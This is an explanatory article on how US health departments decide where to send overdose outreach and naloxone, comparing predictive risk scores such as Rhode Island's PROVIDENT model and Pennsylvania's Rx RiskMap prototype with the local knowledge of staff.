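# How public health officials weigh overdose risk scores against local knowledge

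## How health departments decide where overdose prevention goes

Overdose prevention is public health work to keep people who use drugs alive. In the United States, much of it is handing out naloxone, a medicine that reverses an opioid overdose by restoring breathing. Much of the rest is outreach, in which workers go to streets, camps and parking lots to offer supplies, advice and help getting into treatment. Both depend on being close to the people at risk, and naloxone has to be close enough for someone to give it within minutes.

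US overdose deaths have fallen from a peak of almost 108,000 in 2022 (Cerdá, Neill and colleagues, 2025, *Stemming the Tide of the US Overdose Crisis*). The provisional count for 2025 from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was at least 69,632, according to Drug Policy Facts in *Overdose and Overdose Mortality*. Health departments still have too few workers to cover every place.

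Health departments have to choose where to send limited staff and supplies. Suppose a department has 40 outreach hours a week, 500 naloxone kits for the quarter and ten neighborhoods where people have died of overdoses. An even split gives each neighborhood four hours a week, which may be too few to earn anyone's trust. Concentrating on three neighborhoods leaves the other seven with nothing. Researchers now offer risk scores to help departments choose. A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a person is to overdose, or how many overdoses to expect in an area, over a stated period. There is disagreement about how much people who already know the area well should rely on these scores.

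State officials divide money and naloxone among counties, and county and city health departments choose neighborhoods. Harm reduction organizations decide where to send their own vans and workers. These community groups provide naloxone, clean supplies, support and referrals to people who use drugs. Funders influence all these decisions. The CDC pays for much local work, and according to *Overdose Data to Action*, its summary of what its grants achieved, Arizona redesigned its data dashboards to find areas that needed more help with naloxone distribution. Cerdá and colleagues note that drug companies are also paying state and local governments more than $50 billion over 18 years in opioid settlements, and that 85% of it must go to treatment and prevention.

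People can disagree about where to send naloxone even when they use simple counts instead of risk scores. The Health Policy Institute of Ohio reported in *Ohio's plan for targeted naloxone distribution raises questions* (2021) that in May 2021 the state announced $2.5 million of naloxone for the 23 counties with 80% of its overdose deaths, along with a list of high-need ZIP codes. Officials had used death counts, emergency department visits and population. The group Harm Reduction Ohio proposed a different list, of the ZIP codes with the most Black overdose deaths per capita from 2018 to 2020, because the death rate among Black residents was rising. A predictive model can't settle this disagreement, which was about whose deaths should count most.

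### What departments use now

Surveillance data, the routine counts of overdoses, come mainly from death records, emergency departments and ambulance runs. Death records are the most reliable of these sources and the slowest. A coroner or medical examiner usually needs an autopsy and toxicology tests before certifying an overdose, and may also have to question family and friends. *Enhancing timeliness of drug overdose mortality surveillance* describes how the certificate then goes to the state's vital statistics office and on to the National Center for Health Statistics, which assigns standard codes and returns the record to the state for analysis.

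*Predicting accidental drug overdose as the cause of fatality in near real-time* (Hochstatter, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier figures showing that, on average, 37.8% of overdose death records are ready for analysis in the national database by 13 weeks, 82.7% by 26 weeks and 95.0% by 39 weeks. A department that plans from last quarter's national file therefore sees well under half of that quarter's deaths. Small jurisdictions are worse off. *The changing epidemiology of opioid overdose in Baltimore, Maryland, 2012–2017* describes lags of a year or longer as common, with too few deaths in smaller jurisdictions to reveal much. Some death certificates are also wrong. *Decline in US Drug Overdose Deaths by Region, Substance, and Demographics* gives the example of a coroner who writes "respiratory arrest" for a death that fentanyl caused.

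New York City's medical examiner developed a method to avoid the delay. Investigators classify each suspicious death by what they find within 72 hours, such as drug paraphernalia at the scene or a history of overdose. Hochstatter and colleagues compared these classifications with the final death certificates and found that the method identified 77% of unintentional overdose deaths in 2018, 71% in 2019 and 66% in 2020. Between 15% and 23% of the deaths it flagged had another cause or an undetermined one. These errors are acceptable given how much sooner the data arrive, but the method identifies only people who have already died.

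Emergency department records add people who survived an overdose. Hospitals can send the reason for a visit to the health department within days, before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis, so the early counts are rough. Full hospitalization records are more reliable but arrive later. *Identification of factors associated with opioid-related and hepatitis C virus-related hospitalisations* reports that researchers in South Carolina worked with a one-year lag. Neither source includes people who never reach a hospital.

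Ambulance records include some of those people, since paramedics treat overdoses that never become hospital visits, as *The Detection of Opioid Misuse and Heroin Use From Paramedic Response Documentation* points out. The records also give a location, which outreach planners want most. But an overdose leaves no ambulance record when a friend gives naloxone and nobody calls 911, and not every agency uses the records it has. *Variations in the California Emergency Medical Services Response to Opioid Use Disorder* found that 76% of the state's local emergency medical agencies collected overdose data and 48% linked them to hospital and coroner outcomes. Among agencies with a regular quality review, only 38% looked at where crews had given naloxone.

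Departments turn these counts into hotspot maps. In an example from the Council of State and Territorial Epidemiologists (CSTE), city-wide alerts did little for outreach in Washington, D.C., because the city is so dense. Its health department instead looks for clusters, such as three overdoses within 500 feet in 24 hours, and shares neighborhood maps with partners. In a neighborhood of 1,000 people, one death is a rate of 100 per 100,000 and a second death doubles it, so a small area may have the highest rate on the map by chance. Statisticians deal with this by smoothing, which moves extreme rates toward the average, especially where few people live. In *Risk factors for persistent fatal opioid-involved overdose clusters in Massachusetts 2011–2021*, smoothed rates identified clusters in sparsely populated places earlier than raw rates did.

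Prescription monitoring data track dispensed drugs rather than overdoses. All 50 states and the District of Columbia have a prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP), a database of every controlled drug that pharmacies dispense, with the patient and the prescriber. Many states designed theirs to help police investigate drug crime, and doctors now check them before prescribing opioids. The data are unusually complete because the law requires pharmacies to report, and they link a patient's prescriptions across pharmacies. They do not include fentanyl bought from street dealers.

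Health departments often work with simple data tools. In *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic*, Sivaraman, Kwak and colleagues (2025) spoke with officials from three Pennsylvania health departments. The officials got prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP) data from quarterly state reports and simple dashboards, and the data were days to months old. The two larger departments made basic charts from local data, while the smallest made simple charts of deaths and naloxone use only when someone needed them. None of the three was accustomed to predictive modeling.

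The rest of the information comes from partner reports and staff experience. *A data-driven approach to implementing the HPTN 094 complex intervention INTEGRA* (Smith, Perez-Brumer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a supervisor on a mobile clinic project in Houston rode along with the fire department's overdose outreach worker and told the clinic team where overdoses were clustering. Such information can arrive the same day, but it covers only the places where somebody has a contact.

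### What a risk score adds

A risk score uses many of the same records to estimate what will happen in the coming months. The steps are roughly these:

1. Analysts gather past data on many people or areas, such as prescriptions, earlier overdoses, income and housing.
2. They choose an outcome and a period, for instance a fatal overdose within six months, and fit a model that links the earlier data to the later outcome.
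3. They run the model on current data, which gives each person or area a score.
4. They rank the scores from highest to lowest.
5. They draw a cut-off, and whatever lies above it gets priority.

The cut-off usually depends on resources and has little to do with statistics. In Rhode Island, where researchers forecast deaths by census block group (a small census area that stands in for a neighborhood), Cerdá and colleagues explain that the cut-off was the top 20% because that was what local partners had the resources to cover. An area just below the cut-off may have nearly the same score as one just above it, and would be included if there were more outreach staff.

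Many overdose scores describe individual patients and are meant for clinicians. *Opportunities for opioid overdose prediction* (Allen and Cerdá, 2022) discusses one that estimates three-month overdose risk for people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Its developers built it on Pennsylvania data and tested it in Arizona, where it reached a C-statistic of 0.817. This means that when one patient who went on to overdose was compared with one who did not, the model gave the first a higher score about 82% of the time. A doctor can respond to a high score by prescribing naloxone alongside an opioid or by offering treatment, but it is not yet known whether using the scores this way helps patients. Results are expected by mid-2027 from a trial that pairs such scores with prompts to primary care clinicians. The trial's protocol, *Machine Learning Prediction and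 Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, warns that several prediction tools have already entered practice with limited validation.

Health departments deciding where to send a van need risk scores for areas, which analysts can build directly from data about places. In 2018, for example, a Rhode Island project gave census tracts "vulnerability scores" for drug-related harms (Yedinak, Krieger and colleagues, 2024, *Public Health Dashboards in Overdose Prevention*).

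The other route is to average patient scores, and the Pennsylvania prototype took it. Sivaraman and colleagues started with 2.8 million people in the state's PDMP and computed, for each person and each week, the probability of a fatal opioid overdose within six months. They multiplied each probability by 10,000 to get a readable number, then averaged by county and by ZIP area, the census version of a postal code area. For an area with *n* patients whose probabilities are *p*₁ to *pₙ*:

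area score = 10,000 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *pₙ*) / *n*

An average of 8 means eight expected deaths per 10,000 patients over the six months. One patient with an unusually high score can distort the average. If 99 patients in an area score 5 and one scores 500, the average is almost 10, about double the typical score. So the researchers also computed the share of an area's patients whose scores are in the top tenth statewide. That share is 10% statewide by definition, and in the example it would be at most 1%.

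The *n* counts only patients with a recorded prescription, so the average leaves out residents who buy all their drugs on the street. Ranking areas by average can also place an area with fewer expected deaths above one with more. An area with 200 patients and an average of 20 should expect 0.4 deaths, while one with 5,000 patients and an average of 8 should expect 4. The first area ranks higher, but a department with kits to hand out might well prefer the second.

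### Local knowledge, fit and override

Local knowledge, also called situational knowledge, is what staff know about their area from outreach, partners and recent events, whether or not it is in any dataset. For example, a methadone clinic may close, leaving its patients to find an alternative within days. Police may clear an encampment, forcing the people there to move elsewhere. Fentanyl may turn up in the cocaine supply, and people with no tolerance for opioids may overdose. An outreach worker may hear of any of these within a day. One of the Pennsylvania officials listed the questions that the department keeps asking: "Is there something new in the drug market? Did a facility close?"

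The fullest record of local knowledge in use comes from the Houston clinic project, which ran in five cities. Its teams picked 24 priority neighborhoods from HIV and overdose surveillance data, then sent out vans offering HIV care and opioid treatment to people who inject drugs. Smith and colleagues report that over two years the teams worked in 18 of the 24 and added 17 others. New York's team had worked only in East Harlem for more than a year when police set up an outdoor command post on a main drug-buying route, and the site became unworkable. Elsewhere, people sleeping in an encampment would not walk two blocks to the van, and one Houston neighborhood had too little parking.

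The death rates may still have been useful for deciding where to put naloxone. The project needed people who inject drugs and would enroll in a trial, a narrower group than the people who need naloxone. Houston's Sunnyside had the third-highest overdose death rate of the 24 neighborhoods, 151.7 per 100,000, but a resident told staff that most drug use there was crack that people did not inject. Sunnyside was therefore a poor place to recruit for the trial, though it may have been an excellent place to leave naloxone.

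Officials can also check a model's fit, meaning how well its data, outcome, time period and geographic units match the decision and the place where it is used. Prescription records fit an epidemic of prescribed painkillers better than one of street fentanyl. A model of deaths may be a weak guide to nonfatal overdoses, and a six-month forecast is more useful for deciding where to put a naloxone vending machine than for planning an outreach team's route tonight. Geographic units can also fit poorly, since a ZIP area can cross a county line and include streets where the department has no authority.

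An override is a decision to depart from a score or ranking, either by skipping a high-ranked area or by going to a low-ranked one. A team that chose areas without looking at the ranking has not overridden it, which matters when researchers count overrides. The reason for an override also matters, since staff who skip an area because of gunfire may still agree that people there are at high risk.

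Few officials want either risk scores or staff judgment alone to decide where prevention goes. Those who favor relying on predictions argue that departments otherwise respond to past deaths or go where they already have contacts, and that a forecast can get help to a place before the next spike in overdoses. They would still have local partners help design the model and decide how to work in the areas it selects. Officials who put local knowledge first argue that the drug supply changes faster than anyone rebuilds a model, and that the people in most danger are often missing from its data. They would use the score as one source among several, to check a hunch or support a request for funding.

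## The case for letting predictions steer outreach

The main argument for prediction is that a good enough forecast could get help to a neighborhood before the deaths begin. Cerdá and colleagues write that the overdose crisis changes so fast that past deaths may not show where the risk is now. A neighborhood with many deaths two years ago may not be where people die this winter, particularly if dealers there have started selling something different.

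Cerdá and colleagues call machine learning a "decision support tool", and departments would still use their other data. *An overdose forecasting dashboard* (Krieger, Yedinak and colleagues, 2025) describes community organizations in Rhode Island that planned outreach with both forecasts and surveillance data.

Several people who make this argument, including Magdalena Cerdá, Daniel Neill and Brandon Marshall, helped build the Rhode Island model they use as their main example.

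### How the Rhode Island model works

The model belongs to PROVIDENT (Preventing Overdose using Information and Data from the Environment), a project of university researchers and the Rhode Island Department of Health. The state has 39 cities and towns and 815 census block groups. The researchers left out six block groups that were unpopulated or had special uses, such as airports, and treated the other 809 as neighborhoods. Each has roughly 600 to 3,000 residents.

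Before using the model, the researchers and the health department agreed on what it had to achieve. According to Cerdá and colleagues, the project aimed to prevent 40% of overdose deaths within five years, and local partners could cover 20% of neighborhoods. The neighborhoods selected therefore had to contain at least 40% of the state's overdose deaths over the next six months. Locating deaths is much easier than preventing them, and if those neighborhoods contained exactly 40%, outreach workers would have to prevent every death there to reach the project's goal.

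The health department also required at least one prioritized neighborhood in every municipality, so that the project would not send everything to a few hard-hit cities. The researchers needed the rule too, because their trial randomly assigned whole municipalities to receive predictions or to carry on as usual. They acknowledge that a low-risk town always gets a place on the list, even if it displaces a city neighborhood with a higher predicted risk.

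The model uses five kinds of data, most of which other health departments could also get:

- unintentional overdose deaths, which are also the outcome that the model predicts
- ambulance runs for nonfatal opioid overdoses
- prescription monitoring data on opioid painkillers and on buprenorphine, a medicine that treats opioid addiction
- the American Community Survey, in which the Census Bureau collects data on income, housing and population
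- public records of land use, health care and social services

The researchers built two models from these data and combined them. One uses gradient boosting, which builds a long series of small decision trees. Each tree sorts neighborhoods with a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether they had more than three ambulance runs. Each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' error, and the model's prediction is the sum of all the trees' outputs.

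The other model uses Super Learner, which runs several methods side by side, checks each one on data held back from the fitting, and gives more weight to those with smaller errors. In Rhode Island the methods were elastic net (a regression that shrinks the influence of weak variables), random forest (an average of many separately built decision trees) and another set of gradient-boosted trees. The researchers then tried weights for the two models in steps of 0.02 and kept the pair that put the most deaths inside the selected 20%:

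final score = 0.92 × gradient boosting + 0.08 × Super Learner

The final score is therefore nearly all gradient boosting.

The predictions cover six months, which the health department considered a realistic time for organizations to change where they work. To predict deaths in the second half of 2019, gradient boosting used data from the previous two half-years, while Super Learner used only the most recent one. The researchers then moved the window forward six months and repeated the process. These forecasts still depend on old records. They can only beat a map of past deaths if ambulance runs, prescriptions, housing and other data add information about where the next deaths will be.

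The researchers tested the model on two half-years kept out of the training data, then validated it on the next two once the death records had come in. For comparison, they ranked neighborhoods by deaths during the training periods, as an approximation of the department's usual practice, and applied the same rule of one neighborhood per municipality. The capture rate is the share of all later overdose deaths that fall inside the selected neighborhoods.

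| Six-month period | Capture rate of the model | Capture rate of the ranking by past deaths |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2019 (test) | 37.0% | 34.9% |
| January–June 2020 (test) | 43.3% | 32.1% |
| July–December 2020 (validation) | 42.4% | 36.4% |
| January–June 2021 (validation) | 45.7% | 36.0% |

The model averaged 40.2% in the test periods and 44.1% in the validation periods. The validation figure is better evidence because the researchers used the test results to help choose the model. They chose the combined model because it averaged over 40%, while gradient boosting alone reached 39.5%. Both validation periods also ended before the trial began in November 2021, so outreach guided by the predictions can't have changed the death counts.

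All the training data came from before the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted both the drug supply and the services for people who use drugs. The model did no worse afterwards. This is some evidence that the model can cope with a changing epidemic, although the result comes from one small state with unusually good data.

### What a 44% capture rate means

Suppose 200 people die of overdoses in Rhode Island in six months, a little more than the average of 179 that Halifax, Allen and colleagues report for 2019 to 2021 in *Evaluating the predictive performance of different data sources to forecast overdose deaths*. The model prioritizes 162 of the 809 neighborhoods, and 88 of the deaths (44%) occur in them.

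| | Neighborhoods | Deaths | Deaths per neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritized | 162 | 88 | 0.54 |
| Not prioritized | 647 | 112 | 0.17 |
| All | 809 | 200 | 0.25 |

Picking 162 neighborhoods at random would cover about 40 of the 200 deaths. The 162 that the model selects cover 88, a little more than twice as many. A prioritized neighborhood has, on average, about three times as many deaths as one off the list. But the other 112 deaths happen in neighborhoods the model did not select, so a department that sent all its outreach to the prioritized ones would have no outreach in the neighborhoods where most of the deaths happen.

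The average number of deaths in any one neighborhood is small. If deaths scatter at random around these averages (a Poisson distribution), the chance that a prioritized neighborhood has no death in six months is e^(−0.54), or about 58%. About 94 of the 162 prioritized neighborhoods would then have no death, while around 103 neighborhoods off the list would have at least one. An outreach worker in a prioritized neighborhood will probably see no death there in half a year, and may well hear of several elsewhere. The worker could reasonably conclude that the model is useless, even though it is performing exactly as its developers said it would.

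Waiting longer helps less than one might expect. Even if nothing changed for three years, about one in six prioritized neighborhoods would have had no more than one death, while over a quarter of the others would have had two or more. A drug market is also unlikely to stay the same for that long.

*Area-specific autoencoder spatiotemporal graph neural networks for opioid overdose death prediction* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Ohio to work out how chance affects death counts. When *m* deaths are expected in an area, chance alone typically moves the count up or down by about √*m*, so the ratio of signal to noise is *m*/√*m*, or √*m*. One prioritized neighborhood in the example has 0.54 expected deaths and a ratio of about 0.7, so the noise is larger than the signal. All 162 together have about 88 expected deaths and a ratio of about 9.4. Analysts can therefore check whether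 the list as a whole works, but nobody can check a single neighborhood's prediction from experience there.

Chen and colleagues recommend predicting death counts for areas of at least 30,000 people, at least ten times the population of a Rhode Island neighborhood. When they tried to predict deaths by ZIP area in Ohio, their error was 163% on a scale where the worst possible score is 200%, and they ended up forecasting by county. A county forecast is more reliable but of little use to a team choosing a street corner. The PROVIDENT researchers have a partial answer, which is that outreach planners need a list of neighborhoods that contains more deaths than the lists they could make otherwise, even if the predicted count for each neighborhood is inaccurate.

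### Whether simpler rankings do as well

Without the model, officials could still choose neighborhoods by past deaths, which any health department can list. In the validation periods, a ranking by past deaths captured 36.2% of deaths. In the example, that would be 72 deaths against the model's 88, so outreach guided by the model would cover neighborhoods with 16 more deaths over six months. It would not necessarily prevent those deaths, because some of those people would have died even with an outreach team nearby.

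The model also directs help to different people than a ranking by past deaths does. In the validation periods, it selected 52.5% of urban neighborhoods with a majority of non-White residents, compared with 42.7% for the ranking. It selected 5.0% of majority-White urban neighborhoods, compared with 13.4% for the ranking. Cerdá and colleagues list equity among the issues researchers should settle with local partners, and a health department would want to examine these shares even if the two lists captured the same number of deaths.

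A simple average of past deaths can identify high-risk areas about as well as complex models. In *Spatiotemporal forecasting of opioid-related fatal overdoses*, Heuton, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) compared eight methods for predicting yearly opioid deaths in 1,620 census tracts in Massachusetts and 1,328 in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. They assumed that a department could work in 100 tracts. In Massachusetts, 100 tracts chosen at random would have covered about 124 deaths a year. The 100 tracts with the highest average deaths over the previous four years, which an analyst could find with a spreadsheet, covered 295, and the two best models each covered 305. In Cook County, the four-year average covered 505 deaths and the best complex model covered 504. A neural network designed for overdose forecasting did worse than the four-year average in both places.

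The researchers had tuned the average, however, by trying different numbers of years and keeping the number that worked best on an earlier year's deaths. They think last year's deaths alone make a poor baseline, and so does an average over too many years. The ranking in the Rhode Island comparison used whatever years the training data covered, so a tuned average might have come closer to the model. Heuton and colleagues complain that many forecasting studies, including an early PROVIDENT study, leave out such averages.

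Their results don't transfer directly to Rhode Island. They used census tracts and full years, so each area had more deaths to average than Rhode Island's block groups have in six months, and a past average should work better. Their 100 chosen tracts were also only 6% of the tracts in Massachusetts. They divide the deaths in the chosen tracts by the deaths in the 100 tracts that someone with perfect hindsight would have chosen, and the best models scored 62% on this measure. The PROVIDENT team divides by all deaths in the state, so the 62% can't be compared with Rhode Island's 44%.

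Both teams agree that researchers should judge a model by the areas it selects. The usual measures of error treat every area alike, including the hundreds that would get no outreach van. In Massachusetts, Heuton and colleagues found two models that were both among the best by a standard error measure, but one would have led a department to tracts with 18 more deaths a year than the other would have. *Decision-aware training of spatiotemporal forecasting models to select a top K subset* (2025) trains models directly to choose a good set of areas, which gave better selections than ordinary training on all three of its forecasting tasks.

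Halifax and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original PROVIDENT model, tested how much of its complexity is necessary. They describe the model as too demanding for most health departments to copy, since it needs two programming languages and a lot of computing. They used Rhode Island data from 2019 to 2021 to compare ordinary linear regression with random forests, and tried different combinations of data sources. They also added a source that the original model lacked, the records of people released from prison or jail, who are at high risk of overdose.

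Linear regression, the simpler method, did slightly better than random forests on average. Four of the linear models met the 40% target when they selected 20% of neighborhoods, but no random forest did. One of the four used all the data. The other three each combined census data with only one other source: ambulance runs, prescription monitoring data or prison releases.

Census data combined with the previous six months' overdose deaths did not reach 40% either, which is fairly good evidence against the objection that last period's counts would do just as well as the model. Halifax and colleagues also ranked neighborhoods by a single variable, such as the number of ambulance runs, and these rankings often performed nearly as well as the full models. The models had a clearer advantage when the list covered 15% or 20% of neighborhoods. A department that can work in only 5% of neighborhoods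 may get little from a model that it couldn't get from ambulance records.

These studies support forecasting more than they support complicated machine learning. A department that plans from last quarter's deaths could probably do better with a four-year average or a small regression. The evidence that something like the full PROVIDENT model would do even better is weaker and comes from that model's developers.

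### Hotspots that staff already know

None of these studies compared a model with human judgment. In Rhode Island, the ranking by past deaths stood in for usual practice, but nobody asked outreach workers which 162 neighborhoods they would choose. Experienced staff may already know where people have been dying for years, and a model that sent them back to the same places would add nothing.

Cerdá and colleagues concede that data that do not change over time may only identify communities where the risk is high and stable. Census estimates of poverty and housing, for example, change very little from one half-year to the next. Treatment data have a different weakness, because they describe people already in contact with services. Halifax and colleagues built models in which over half of the prescription monitoring variables concerned buprenorphine, and they warn that relying heavily on such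 data could favor neighborhoods that already have treatment.

Proponents reply that the list changes too much for anyone to keep it in their head. In *Trajectories of neighborhood-level overdose risk predictions for prioritization of harm reduction services*, Skinner, Goedel and colleagues (2025) followed the 809 neighborhoods through six sets of PROVIDENT predictions between November 2021 and August 2024. In each period a neighborhood was either on the high-risk list or off it, which allows 64 histories, and 60 of them occurred. The model always labeled 7.9% of neighborhoods high risk. Another 18.7% were on the list in several periods, in various patterns, and the remaining 73.4% were rarely or never on it.

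About 64 neighborhoods were always on a list of roughly 162, and these are presumably the ones staff know best. Skinner and colleagues found that neighborhoods labeled high-risk more consistently tended to be poorer and to have fewer White residents. The other 98 or so spots, about 60% of the list, went to neighborhoods that were not on it every time. If those changes follow real changes in risk, a team that visits only the familiar hotspots will keep missing places that need outreach, which would be the best reason to have a forecast.

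But the labels are predictions, so a change of label does not mean that deaths rose or fell. Each neighborhood has so few deaths that a single death or a couple of ambulance runs could move one near the cut-off onto or off the list. Researchers could test how much of this movement reflects real changes in risk by comparing later deaths in neighborhoods that had just joined the list with later deaths in those that had just left. If the neighborhoods that joined had clearly more deaths, outreach teams would have good reason to follow the list when it changes.

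## The case for putting local knowledge first

Officials who put local knowledge first can accept all of the Rhode Island researchers' findings about their model and still not want it to determine where outreach goes. A six-month ranking made in July stays the same until January, whatever outreach workers hear in the meantime. A health department also needs help from county leaders, police and hospitals, and may struggle to get it with a risk score it can't explain.

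The most direct evidence of what health officials think comes from Pennsylvania, where Sivaraman and colleagues showed a prototype to staff from three county health departments. None of the departments used it to decide where to send workers or naloxone, so the study shows officials' attitudes toward a risk score but not how often they would override its recommendations.

### What the Pennsylvania officials saw

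The prototype, Rx RiskMap, was a design probe, a working or partly working tool that researchers show to intended users before deployment to learn what they need and what they object to. Some of the researchers had designed the underlying patient risk model for doctors to use, and wanted to know whether averaging its scores by area would help health departments.

Rx RiskMap opened with a map of Pennsylvania that shaded each ZIP area or county by its risk score. Users could shade the map by another variable, such as the share of prescriptions that patients paid for in cash. A slider moved the map from week to week. When users clicked on an area, or drew a loop around several, a chart compared the selection with the state average over time. They could then freeze that selection and compare it with another.

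Two more charts helped explain the score. "Important Variables" listed the variables that contributed most to an area's score that week. "Weekly Changes" listed the five variables that had changed most since the week before, and a caption showed whether the change came from new, departing or existing patients. To protect privacy, the researchers left an area blank on the map in any week it had fewer than 20 patients.

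Eleven officials took part, including public health experts, medical staff and people in finance and administration. Each department got a link to the prototype, then joined a 30- to 45-minute focus group by video call. The first author demonstrated the tool and asked what people thought of the score, its presentation and how it might fit into their work. The researchers could not record the sessions, so three or four of them took notes. Two authors labeled passages in the notes with short descriptions, or codes, and sorted the 157 codes into six themes. They coded different note-takers' versions of the same moment separately, so 157 is not a count of distinct opinions.

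The officials' words come from notes, so some may be approximate. The officials may also have been more polite about the tool because they were talking to people who had helped build it. The researchers tried to limit this by asking anyone with authority over funding to leave first and by stressing that the tool was preliminary. Most of the views they report from the smallest county came from one official.

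### What the officials liked and what they objected to

Much of the enthusiasm was for the map. An official in one county, which had not yet started mapping its own data, thought the prototype offered more than anything else the department had for prescription data. Officials in two counties were excited about a dashboard that could update more often than the state's reports. The prototype could not yet do this, since its scores covered December 2020 to June 2021.

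All three departments wanted material that would persuade other organizations. One official said that many of the department's partners have no staff who can work with data, and that these partners love heat maps. Officials also hoped that showing they could use data well would lead hospitals and other agencies to share more of it. Some could imagine using the predictions to plan outreach where they expected many overdoses. But a department could have the maps, the fresher data and the pictures for partners without making any predictions.

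The main objection was that prescription data leave out the people officials most want to reach. An official in one county pointed out that people in the data are at least seeing a provider, and that some people with no medical care or prescriptions are at greater risk. The officials' work had also shifted from prescription drug misuse toward stimulants and more dangerous illegal opioids. One said, "people aren't dying for the same reason as they were 5-10 years ago." Two counties in particular were relying less and less on prescription data. Prescription records can still correlate with deaths from street drugs, so these objections do not prove that the model ranked areas wrongly.

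Officials also found the map's ZIP code areas awkward, because they did not match the places officials divide resources among and some crossed county lines. Officials suggested using census tracts or neighborhoods instead, though risk scores for these would be harder to calculate from prescription records. One wanted the map to show hospitals, to judge how far people would have to travel for help. The county map avoided the boundary problem, but officials rarely used it because it showed too little detail.

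Officials disagreed about whether demographics should affect the score, but they all wanted to see them on the dashboard. The model used age and gender but not race or ethnicity. One official said that an unexpected trend in age or gender could itself be an alert. Another saw ethical problems in targeting by demographics, but thought officials could use the data to argue for programs for women or older people.

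The official from the smallest county said that the score only highlighted places the department already knew were high-risk. But the prototype showed scores for a past period, so the department had already had time to learn where the overdoses were. A current forecast might have been more surprising. In a fairer test, officials would list their highest-risk areas before seeing the map, and researchers would compare that list and the model's with later deaths. The remark is one person's impression, and it suggests that the model's scores matched the judgment of someone who knew the county well.

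### Why the score did not fall

Officials in all three departments liked the chart of important variables, but several had trouble interpreting it. One official moved the slider through the weeks, saw the biggest factor changing in what seemed a good direction, and asked, "Then why isn't the risk score going down?"

The chart used SHAP values (Shapley Additive Explanations), a common way to explain a model's predictions. For each patient, SHAP takes the difference between the patient's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the variables. A positive value means that a variable raised the patient's prediction, and a negative value means that it lowered it. Rx RiskMap averaged these values each week over all the patients in an area.

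Sivaraman and colleagues give two reasons why a variable can change while the score does not. One is that other variables are changing too. Suppose the model's average prediction is 5 deaths per 10,000 patients, and three variables account for the rest of an area's score:

| | Last week | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5 | 5 |
| Opioid dose | +4 | +2 |
| Overlapping prescriptions | +2 | +3 |
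| Cash payments | +1 | +2 |
| **Area score** | **12** | **12** |

The contribution of the biggest factor, opioid dose, has halved, but the other two have each risen by 1, so the score is still 12. An official who watches only the top bar would expect the score to have fallen by 2.

The other reason is that an area's score is an average over many patients, and the patients change. Suppose an area has only two patients in the data. Patient A then drops out after six months without a new prescription, and Patient C enters:

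| Week | Patient | Opioid dose | All other variables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | A | +6 | +3 | 14 |
| Last week | B | +2 | +3 | 10 |
| **Last week** | **Average** | **+4** | **+3** | **12** |
| This week | B | +2 | +3 | 10 |
| This week | C | 0 | +9 | 14 |
| **This week** | **Average** | **+1** | **+6** | **12** |

The average contribution of opioid dose has dropped from 4 to 1 only because patient A is no longer in the data. If a doctor stopped A's prescription and A now buys fentanyl on the street, A is in more danger than before, even though the chart seems to show progress on opioid doses. The caption about departing patients could alert a careful user, but it would not include what happened to A.

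Another official noticed that the dose of prescribed opioids had a negative SHAP value in some ZIP areas, although higher doses ought to raise the risk. The researchers suggest that doctors may already watch patients on high doses closely, which would reduce deaths among them. A simpler explanation may be that patients in those areas had lower doses than most. SHAP compares each prediction with the average, so a variable that raises risk can have a negative value where its level is unusually low.

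The official who asked about the score also wanted to know what the department should do if it acted on the important variables and the score did not change. SHAP can't be used to decide this, because it shows how a model arrived at a score, not what would prevent an overdose. For example, a model may give a higher score to patients who pay cash because they are more likely to be hiding prescriptions from an insurer. If pharmacies stopped accepting cash, the area's score would fall, but the patients might be no safer.

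Sivaraman and colleagues recommend designing explanations so that changes in them match changes in the score. In the first example, a chart could show the change since last week as −2 for dose, +1 for overlapping prescriptions and +1 for cash payments, so an official could see why the total had not changed. This would reduce the confusion, but the department would still have to decide what to do. The variables themselves were also hard to understand. One kind measured the cumulative monthly difference in a patient's prescribed opioid dose, which is difficult to explain to a county commissioner.

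### Comparisons and thresholds

Officials found it hard to act on a score by itself. If a ZIP area has a score of 12, a department needs to know whether that is high, whether it is rising and how to respond. One official wondered how to turn the score into an "elevator pitch" that would get the region's leaders to act.

The prototype compared each area with the state, but an official in a high-risk county wanted to compare ZIP areas with the county average. Suppose the state averages 8, the county averages 14, and two of the county's ZIP areas score 12 and 17. Both are well above the state average, which might help the county ask the state for money. But only the second is above the county average, and the county needs that comparison when it decides where to send its own van.

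Another official suggested comparing an area with its own past. A fall from 12.2 to 11.8 would show that things were "going in the right direction." This comparison is easy to explain, but the change may not mean much. If the figures were deaths per 10,000 patients, expected deaths in an area with 5,000 patients would have fallen from 6.1 to 5.9. That could happen because a few patients with high scores left the data.

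A threshold would be simpler still. The official from the smallest county said talking to partners is easier when a score is above a certain level, as long as somebody can tell them what to do about it. A department might decide, for example, that any ZIP area above 15 gets an extra outreach shift and a delivery of naloxone. Sivaraman and colleagues think such rules could help if validation studies show that the score works better than a few ordinary indicators. They also suggest that a department could set a target for counting a program as a success, such as a certain percentage fall in the score.

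But they warn, citing earlier research in child welfare agencies, that rigid policies can breed mistrust when managers use them to make staff rely on a model. In overdose prevention, a worker might have to spend a shift in a ZIP area that scores 15.1 while people are overdosing in one that scores 14.8. A target for the score could also reward a drop that doesn't reflect lower risk. In the example with two patients, if A had left the data and C had never arrived, the area's score would have fallen from 12 to 10. A program aiming for a 10% reduction would have counted as a success, even if A was now using street fentanyl.

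### The score as one signal among several

Even an accurate score would leave out much of what officials need to know. A neighborhood that has lost its methadone clinic may have the same high score as one with fentanyl in its cocaine supply, but the first needs another way to get treatment and the second needs naloxone. To choose the right response, officials need information from someone who knows the local conditions.

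The official from the smallest county wanted to lay other information, such as death rates and police and ambulance data, over the risk map. "We can look at this, and we can look at 10 other datasets," the official said. Officials in another county wanted data on housing and on infections that can spread through shared needles. One wanted systematic reports of nonfatal overdoses, because the department was not doing enough for the people who survive them.

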